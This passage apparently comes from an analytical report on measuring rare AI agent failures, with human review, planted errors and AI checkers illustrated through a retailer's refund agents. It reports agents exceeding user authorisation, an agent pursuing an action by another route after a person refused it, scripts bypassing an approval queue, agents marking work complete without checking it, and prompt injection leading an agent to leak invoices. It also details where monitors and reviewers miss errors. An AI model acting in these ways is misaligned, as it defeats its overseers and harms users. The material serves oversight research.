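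Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15. In practice, the researchers transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory gives the reason to expect a straight line.

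Most of the experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

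In these tests, the researchers could compute the probability of one specific answer directly from the model. But an agent's action usually follows from many steps, so the retailer would have to run each test request many times and count the bad outcomes. With 1,000 requests and 100 runs of each, a person or a program would have to judge 100,000 results. Jones and colleagues tried repeated runs on a smaller scale, counting any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information as a success. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

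The forecast also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the ten highest probabilities already show the shape of the extreme end. Neither assumption is safe if people are trying to beat the system. Once fraudsters discover a story that the agents believe, they will submit it thousands of times, and last month's requests may contain nothing like it. The method seems most useful for showing that a risk is growing towards a worrying level while there is still time to act, but it is not accurate enough to prove that a risk is negligible.

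### Looking for the failures themselves

Most organisations look for severe failures rather than try to measure their rate. They often pay people, or use other AI models, to try to make the agents fail, which is known as red-teaming. The retailer's red team might forge receipts, or hide instructions to the agent in a customer's message. If the team gets a $1,000,000 payment approved, the retailer has found a flaw that years of random sampling would probably have missed, and can fix it.

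But the red team's cases, like any hand-picked sample, can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such cases come up in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. If the team finds nothing, the agents may be safe, or the team may not have been skilled enough to find the failures.

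Reports of incidents and near misses have the advantage of coming from real use. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, held about 1,200 incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that such counts don't measure risk, because the number of reports depends on how often the systems fail, how much people use them, and how likely anyone is to notice and report a failure. If reports double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, provided people report the same share of failures as before.

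Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies to report both their collisions and their mileage. For most other AI systems, Abraham and colleagues suggest having experts judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established, much as health agencies do when data on a disease is incomplete. The retailer has somewhat better data than a public database because it knows how many decisions its agents made, but it still doesn't know what share of the failures its staff and customers report.

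Oversampling high-stakes actions can make severe failures easier to catch. Suppose severe failures can happen only in 20,000 of the million decisions, such as those that change a customer's bank details or refund a large business order. If the staff read 2,500 of these at random and 500 of the remaining 980,000, the chance of catching at least one of the ten severe failures rises from 3% to 74%. The staff can still estimate the overall failure rate because the sample is stratified.

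The estimate will be rough. Even if reviewers find no severe failures in the 2,500 decisions they read, the high-stakes group could still contain more than 20, costing over $20 million. Reading all 20,000 would cost $100,000 a month and remove that uncertainty, except for reviewers' mistakes. Either approach depends on the retailer knowing where severe failures can happen. If some are among the 980,000 decisions that looked routine, 500 reads will almost certainly miss them.

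## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A reviewer can read a wrong decision and miss the error. In a test of 1,053 people approving an AI agent's commands, 86% let a clearly dangerous command through. If the retailer's staff did as badly, they could read all 20,000 high-stakes decisions and still miss most of the severe failures.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment where the agent asked permission to run its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor's software replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

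Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused their command. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused just six that the check allowed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the number stopped to 943 and the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check performed equally well throughout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described this as "approval fatigue". Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

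There were enough testers that chance matters little, and the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers weren't working on their own systems, and a developer whose own database was at risk would presumably look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. The 89% depends heavily on which commands were tested, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported.

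The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's usage data is less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Many users have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A high approval rate is poor evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its dates or target. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would keep making the same mistakes without the reviewer.

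Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence for comparing the two methods, because flagged sessions aren't a random sample and people may choose manual approval for their riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

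### What independent studies found

Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the work (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Four independent studies from 2026 measured how well people do this.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs with an AI agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. Hidden attacks then turned the agent against its user. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect.

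Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

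| Study | What people had to notice | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An agent that an attack had turned against them | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | One clearly dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in code that passed its tests | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary approval prompt | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 45% |
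| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 60% |

The tasks differ too much to compare closely, but people did worst when the problem was rare or well hidden. Some of what Yan counted as errors were matters of taste, such as $12 of travel insurance and a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88% allowed the call.

People watching for a signal miss a larger share of them as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. This effect is well documented, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises it. In one of the image-labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. At the retailer, only 1% of decisions are wrong, and perhaps one in 100,000 is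 a severe failure.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't show whether they have missed an error. Dissanayake and colleagues asked the programmers to rate how sure they were that each solution met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where a programmer missed the hidden defect, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

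Some evidence also favours human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. But people in such systems help steer the work, which is a different job from spotting one bad action in a long series of approvals.

### Automation bias

People who use automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount evidence against it. This is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

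The effort that checking takes seems to strongly affect how many errors reviewers catch. Jarmak reviews five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking was easier or mistakes had worse consequences. On this account, a reviewer who skims is weighing ten minutes of work against a small chance of finding an error. Telling reviewers to be more careful neither reduces the work nor raises the chance of finding an error.

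Approval prompts often make an agent's actions hard to check. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine but can do anything the script contains.

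A reviewer may also assume that the agent has tested its own work. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 sessions that one developer ran with a coding agent over about five months, dividing each session into episodes that ran from one human message to the next. In about 23% of the episodes that changed code, no independent check, such as a test or a trial run, followed the last edit. When the agent marked a to-do item complete after editing, it had no such evidence 58% of the time. The developer may have checked the work later, and another person's sessions could look different. But a reviewer who only glances at such work because the agent has marked it complete may be the only one who checks it.

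### Correcting a sample for missed errors

Suppose reviewers notice a share s of the errors they read. If the true error rate is p, a randomly chosen decision is both wrong and noticed with probability s × p. When a sample of n decisions looks clean, the rule of three therefore puts the upper bound on s × p at 3/n, and the upper bound on p is

3/(n × s)

When reviewers miss some errors, the upper bound on the error rate is the ordinary upper bound divided by the catch rate, which is the share of errors they notice. If the retailer's staff read 3,000 decisions and object to none, the bound still depends on their catch rate.

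| Catch rate | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | 1,430 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 7,350 |

The last row uses the figure from Anthropic's test. Staff who spend ten minutes on a refund probably catch more errors than testers clicking through commands, but the retailer can't tell from the clean sample, because careless reviewers produce clean samples too.

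Estimates of the error rate need the same correction. If the staff notice half of all errors and find 15 in a sample of 3,000, the sample probably held about 30. The estimated error rate is then 1%, not 0.5%. The 95% interval is 0.6% to 1.6%, somewhat wider than it would be if the staff noticed every error.

To correct for false alarms as well, let f be the false-alarm rate. The corrected error rate is then

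(share flagged − f)/(s − f)

With a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a true error rate of 1% would produce about 21 objections in 3,000 reads, or 0.7%. The formula converts that 0.7% back to the true 1%. The retailer could also have a second person recheck the 21 objections for about $105. This would remove most of the false alarms but would not find the errors that nobody flagged.

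A low catch rate also makes reviewers less likely to find severe failures. A sample of 2,500 of the high-stakes decisions has a 74% chance of including at least one severe failure, but reviewers who catch 50% of errors have only a 48% chance of noticing one.

Rechecking a sample of what passed gives an estimate of how many errors were missed. Khan and Kumar K S used software to sort the coding episodes, and it labelled 25.1% of them unverified. Khan then checked 30 of those by hand and found that 25 were labelled correctly. He also checked 30 episodes labelled verified and found one mislabelled. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the share of unverified episodes at 23.4% (0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30), with a 95% interval of 17% to 36%.

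That worked because unverified episodes were common. If the retailer rechecked 30 refund decisions that its staff had passed, it would probably find no errors, even if the staff had missed many overall.

### Planting known errors

The retailer can get around this by planting errors of its own. It mixes 100 refund decisions it knows are wrong into the 3,000 that reviewers read that month, without telling them which ones, and counts how many they flag. Anthropic did the same in its test, with one planted command per person.

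If the staff flag 50 of the 100, their catch rate is about 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. If they find no errors in the other 2,900 decisions, the retailer should divide by 40% rather than 50% to be cautious, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.26%, or 2,600 wrong decisions a month. Both the catch rate and the error rate come from samples, so the combined confidence is at least 92.5% rather than 95%. Reading the planted decisions takes $500 of staff time, which seems worth spending to learn whether the other $14,500 of review catches errors.

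The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers resolved between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. A retailer that plants only obvious errors, such as refunds for twice the purchase price, will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch and set its upper bound too low.

Planting errors also makes errors more common in the pile that reviewers check. At a 1% error rate, 2,900 real decisions contain 29 errors, and the planted ones raise the share of wrong decisions to 4.3%. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, planting should make reviewers more alert. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continues.

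Some evidence suggests that feedback of this kind helps. The programmers resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of a single visible failure seems to fade quickly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that planting a few errors every day would work better than running one large test a year.

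Planted errors can also show whether refusing an action prevents it. Jarmak built a queue to hold her agents' actions for human approval, but an audit found that some scripts bypassed it when a component was missing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent continued using another method. The retailer should track some of its planted refunds, with the real payment disabled, to check whether any that reviewers refuse would still have been paid.

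### Fewer and larger decisions

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, so an obvious remedy is to ask them less often, about larger decisions. Some products already have the user approve a plan instead of each step. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that oversight often began before the agent started work, with limits set in advance and plans made jointly.

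But a rejected plan is not necessarily a bad one, because the user may have changed their mind. Asking users less often can also mean they catch fewer errors. Some of Yan's participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Assignment to the groups wasn't entirely random, because later recruits all went to the group with rules.

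How well people review an agent's actions may depend more on the information they see than on how often they have to decide. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary permission prompt, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when the screen also connected those steps to the pending action. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

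With the better screens, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people found the work more demanding. They also refused 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8%. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A retailer could instead hide the agent's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. Jarmak cites a 199-person experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues found that making people stop and think reduced their overreliance on AI, while giving them explanations did not. Participants most disliked the versions that worked best. Jarmak notes that nearly all research of this kind predates agents that work unsupervised for long periods.

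### Reading everything twice

If two reviewers each catch half of all errors, and miss them independently, together they catch 75% of the errors in the decisions they both read. However, they can estimate the error rate more precisely by reading different decisions. If they find no errors, reading 3,000 decisions once gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate, while reading 1,500 decisions twice gives 0.27%.

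Double reading makes more sense when the aim is to stop particular failures. Suppose the retailer reads all 20,000 high-stakes decisions before they take effect, and ten are severe failures. One reading catches five. A second reading would cost another $100,000 and catch an average of 2.5 more, saving $2.5 million. Even if the second reader caught only one in ten of the failures the first missed, the saving would be $500,000. But the retailer would need many more staff, because each full reading takes nearly seven times its present capacity.

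The share of errors caught also depends on how reviewers' verdicts are combined. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that pooling several people's judgments usually reduced the share of targets missed, but not when only 10% of images contained a target. A majority vote lowers the share caught if most people miss the target. For example, if three independent readers each catch 40% of errors, a majority vote catches only 35%. If one objection is enough to stop a decision, the three catch 78%, but they also raise almost three times as many false alarms as one reader would.

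Comparing two readers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If each finds 20 errors and they have 10 in common, the second reader found half of the first one's errors. Presumably that reader finds about half of all errors, so there are about 40 in total, ten of which neither found. The method assumes that the two miss errors independently, and the estimate can be too low when they don't. In Anthropic's test, the testers can be treated as one reader and the automated check as the other. The testers refused 143 commands and the check blocked 937, including 137 that the testers had also refused. The formula gives 978 dangerous commands, 35 of which both missed. There were actually 1,053, and both missed 110.

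### Limits on workload

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that people should approve fewer requests at a stretch. Time per case probably also matters. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. Jarmak also cites a study by Rosbach and colleagues of pathologists working with AI, in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent. None of these researchers directly tested a limit on workload.

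Slower reading also reduces the number of decisions staff can check. If the retailer's staff took 20 minutes over each decision instead of ten, they would read half as many, or 1,500 a month. The upper bound depends on the number of reads multiplied by the catch rate, so the catch rate would have to double to keep the bound the same, which is impossible for staff who already notice 70% of errors. But when someone must approve every high-stakes refund before it goes out, the number of severe failures that get through depends on the catch rate alone, and the extra ten minutes cost only $5.

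## Can AI models do the checking?

An AI model can check all one million refund decisions for $10,000 a month. The same amount would pay staff to read only 2,000 of them. But because nearly all the decisions it checks are correct, many of its flags will be false alarms.

### Why so many flags are wrong

Suppose the retailer's checker still catches 90% of wrong decisions but wrongly flags only 1% of correct ones, instead of 2%. If 1% of decisions are wrong, it flags 9,000 wrong decisions and 9,900 correct ones a month. About 48% of those 18,900 flags are right, and 1,000 wrong decisions pass unflagged.

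The staff can read 3,000 of the flagged decisions. They would find about 1,430 errors, compared with 30 in a random sample of the same size. But another 15,900 flagged decisions remain unread. If the retailer holds up all of those decisions, it delays about 8,300 correct ones. If it lets them through, about 7,600 errors take effect.

The share of flags that are right depends on three rates:

(catch rate × error rate) / (catch rate × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate))

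The same checker gives very different results as the error rate changes.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions a month | Flags a month | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 54,500 | 83% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 18,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,890 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10,009 | 0.09% |

As the agents improve, a growing share of the flags are false alarms. The bottom row describes a checker that looks only for severe failures. It catches nine of the ten but also raises 10,000 false alarms. It may still be worth having, because reading all 10,009 flags would cost about $50,000 and could prevent $9 million of losses.

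Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor way to compare checkers when errors are rare. The retailer's checker judges about 98.9% of decisions correctly, but a program that approves everything would score about 99% without catching a single error.

### Fifty-two real cases

These calculations need a catch rate, which is hard to measure because measuring it requires real failures. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the action check in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised.

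With 10,000 actions, the false-alarm rate is fairly precise, at 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate is less certain because it is based on nine missed cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If a check like this reviewed the retailer's ten severe failures a month, it would miss about one at the bottom of that range and three at the top, a difference of $2 million a month. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 220 real failures, which the retailer would need nearly two years to collect even if it noticed every one.

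The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for an AI model to notice, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

Artificial cases are easier to produce in bulk than real ones. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and the check missed 5.7% of them (interval about 4% to 7%). That interval doesn't overlap with the one for real cases, so a retailer that tested its checker only on invented fraud could get a precise but wrong estimate of its catch rate. The check did much better than human testers in Anthropic's later test, but that test also used planted commands.

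A checker's designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage, which on its own missed about 7% of the real cases and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At the same rates on refunds, the second stage would remove about 80,000 false alarms a month and let about 1,000 more errors through. Nearly 4,000 false alarms would remain, which is still more than the staff can read.

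### Shared blind spots

One way to miss fewer errors is to add a second checker or a whole panel. This helps more when the checkers miss different errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated among nine AI models from seven developers. The models answered 1,000 language-inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. Kohli then calculated the correlation, φ, between the errors of each pair of models. φ is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both models get exactly the same questions wrong. The average across the 36 pairs was 0.391.

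A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges it is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9/4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide nearly 2, and adding more barely helps because the total can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions but were right on only 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

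Kohli got between 1.9 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of inference questions, with different instructions, and when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. People's answers were also correlated, but less so, and ten people gave about four to six effective votes.

None of this involved an agent's actions. The questions were also chosen to include many that people disagree on, and the models got about a third of them wrong, which is far above a 1% error rate. The correlation between refund checkers could be lower or higher than 0.391, but that figure is a more sensible starting assumption than zero.

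Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of the retailer's errors. If they miss them independently, both miss 1%, or 100 errors a month. If their misses are correlated, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

At a correlation of 0.391, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09, or about 4.5%, of errors. Around 450 errors a month therefore pass both, four and a half times as many as if their misses were independent. The second checker still stops about 550 errors that the first one missed. But it also adds about 6,000 false alarms if either checker's flag is enough to stop a decision and their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

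A checker can also be prone to the same mistakes as the agents. For example, it might decide every refund afresh and flag any decision that differs from the agent's. If the checker and the agent are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the checker catches 99% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the checker repeats about 40% of the agent's errors and catches only 60%.

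*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. When one model graded the others using its own answers as the key, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

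Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kohli's models are no longer the best available, but Kim and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

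Buying the second checker from a different supplier therefore adds only limited protection. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts.

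Suppose two refund checkers each miss 10% of errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.36. By the formula, the share of errors that both miss is 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%, while halving both miss rates instead reduces it to 2.0%. So a retailer choosing a second checker should probably care more about its miss rate than about who made it.

An organisation can't learn how many errors its AI checkers share by watching how often they agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges that give scores. If every judge overrates a piece of work by two points, the scores are the same as if the work were two points better and every judge were right. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as a human verdict, or some extra assumption about the task.

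Logical contradictions can provide part of that evidence. The retailer could separately ask two checkers whether a customer is entitled to a refund and whether the customer is not entitled to one. If both checkers say yes to both questions, each must have made a mistake, and nobody has to read the case to know that. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found in tests that these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written verdicts. But the method misses errors when both checkers consistently give the same wrong answer, because neither contradicts itself.

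### Turning AI verdicts into an error rate

The retailer's checker flags 1.89% of decisions when only 1% are wrong, so using the share of flagged decisions as the error rate would give nearly double the true figure. With other AI judges, the mistake can be far larger.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges with workers who had rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the answers in the test acceptable without edits. The 33 AI judges, each a different combination of model and instructions, put the share between 3.0% and 97.9%.

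All 33 AI judges did better than chance at telling which of two answers a worker would prefer. The best agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs, though a simple program that looked only at the words in the answers reached 64.3%. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between workers. Those differences can't explain a range from 3% to 98% on the same answers. A judge may help people decide which refund to read first even if its estimate of how many refunds are wrong is useless.

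The correction for human reviewers' misses and false alarms also works for an AI checker. Choi and colleagues write it in terms of correct decisions instead of errors:

θ = (q − α)/(s − α)

Here θ is the share of decisions that are correct, q is the share the checker accepts, s is the share of correct decisions it accepts, and α is the share of wrong decisions it accepts. The true error rate is 1 − θ.

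The retailer's checker accepts 99% of correct decisions and 10% of wrong ones, and it accepts 98.11% of decisions overall. The formula gives (0.9811 − 0.10)/(0.99 − 0.10) = 0.99, so 99% of decisions are correct.

The retailer has to estimate s and α from decisions people have labelled. Dividing by s − α magnifies the uncertainty in those estimates, especially if the checker accepts wrong decisions almost as often as correct ones.

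If the staff read 3,000 random decisions to estimate the checker's catch and false-alarm rates, the corrected error rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.42 percentage points. If they ignored the checker and just counted the errors they found, the margin would be 0.36 points. Using the checker therefore makes the estimate less precise, even though it catches 90% of errors. This happens because almost all decisions are correct, so even a small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is large compared with a 1% error rate.

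### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the AI verdicts to adjust for luck in the human sample. Suppose the staff read 3,000 random decisions and find 36 errors, or 1.2%. The checker flagged 70 of those 3,000, or 2.33%, but only 1.89% of the full million. The sample happens to contain too many flagged decisions, so it probably also contains too many errors, and the estimate should come down. The formula is

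estimated error rate = h + λ(a − b)

where h is the share of the sample that the staff found wrong, a is the share of all decisions that the checker flagged, and b is the share it flagged in the sample. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the AI verdicts count. If it is 0, the estimate uses only the human verdicts. The basic version of the method sets it to 1.

The best weight for the retailer is about 0.475, because a flagged decision has about a 48% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one about 0.1%. Each surplus flagged decision therefore adds, on average, nearly half an error to the sample. The adjusted estimate is 1.2% + 0.475 × (1.89% − 2.33%), or about 1.0%.

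For a fixed weight, the method is right on average however bad the checker is. If the checker flags at random, the best weight is zero. The sample has to be random so that a and b differ only by chance.

The table compares the methods for the same 3,000 human reads. The last column shows the effective sample size, the term used in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

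| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points | Reads that would give the same margin without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 0.36 | 3,000 |
| Correction formula | 0.42 | 2,200 |
| Prediction-powered, weight of 1 | 0.37 | 2,700 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.27 | 5,200 |

With the best weight, the AI verdicts improve the estimate's precision as much as 2,200 extra reads, which would cost $11,000. Running the checker on all million decisions costs $10,000, so the retailer would save little if it wanted only an estimate. It could get almost the same precision by running the checker on about 100,000 random decisions for $1,000.

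Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples the correction formula is less precise than even the basic version of prediction-powered inference, unless the checker is perfect. They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using two AI judges and hiding 90% of the human votes. In some cases, uncorrected intervals from the AI verdicts missed the true result in all 1,000 repetitions. Prediction-powered intervals with a tuned weight were about 0.27 to 0.30 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those from the correction formula were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the scale.

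The tuned intervals were also unimpressive. Each used only 40 to 50 human votes, which alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. The AI judges seem to have added nothing, because they were not much better than chance at predicting which answer people preferred. In theory, the best weight never makes the result worse, but the analyst has to estimate it from the same few votes, which adds some error.

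A manager who wants to look at the results every day needs anytime-valid intervals here too.

### When AI verdicts save human work

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by about R², the square of the correlation between the AI and human verdicts. The correlation for the retailer's checker is 0.65, so the retailer needs about 42% fewer human labels.

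When errors are rare, R² is close to the catch rate multiplied by the share of flags that are right. For the retailer's checker, that is 0.90 × 0.48, or 43%. A checker that raises many false alarms therefore saves little human labelling, even if it catches nearly every error. If the retailer's checker wrongly flagged 0.4% of correct decisions instead of 1%, nearly 70% of its flags would be right and the saving would rise to about 62%.

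Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The reduction was smaller in their experiments.

The refund example shows why the limit is half. The agents make 10,000 errors, of which the checker catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. The checker's mistakes are those 1,000 misses plus its false alarms. If it makes at least as many mistakes as the agents, it must raise at least 9,000 false alarms, one for every error it catches. At most half of its flags are right, so the saving can't exceed half. This checker raises 9,900 false alarms, so it makes 10,900 mistakes, slightly more than the agents, and its 42% saving is within the limit.

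The limit matters most for the newest models. A company evaluating the best model available has no better one to check it with. But a retailer whose agents run on a cheap model can use a stronger one as the checker and may save more than half.

Choi and colleagues tested how often using an AI judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs. The judge would have reduced the number of labels in only six pairs, and in none of the 56 on a second test in which the questions included images.

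AI judging helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Human-only checking would have needed 1.45 times as many human labels as checking with the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as human-only checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge could get a similar score by accepting almost every answer.

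The AI verdicts also cost money. For the six successful pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label above which using the judge would save money overall. This break-even price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At the retailer's $5 per human review, the judge would save money for five of the six pairs.

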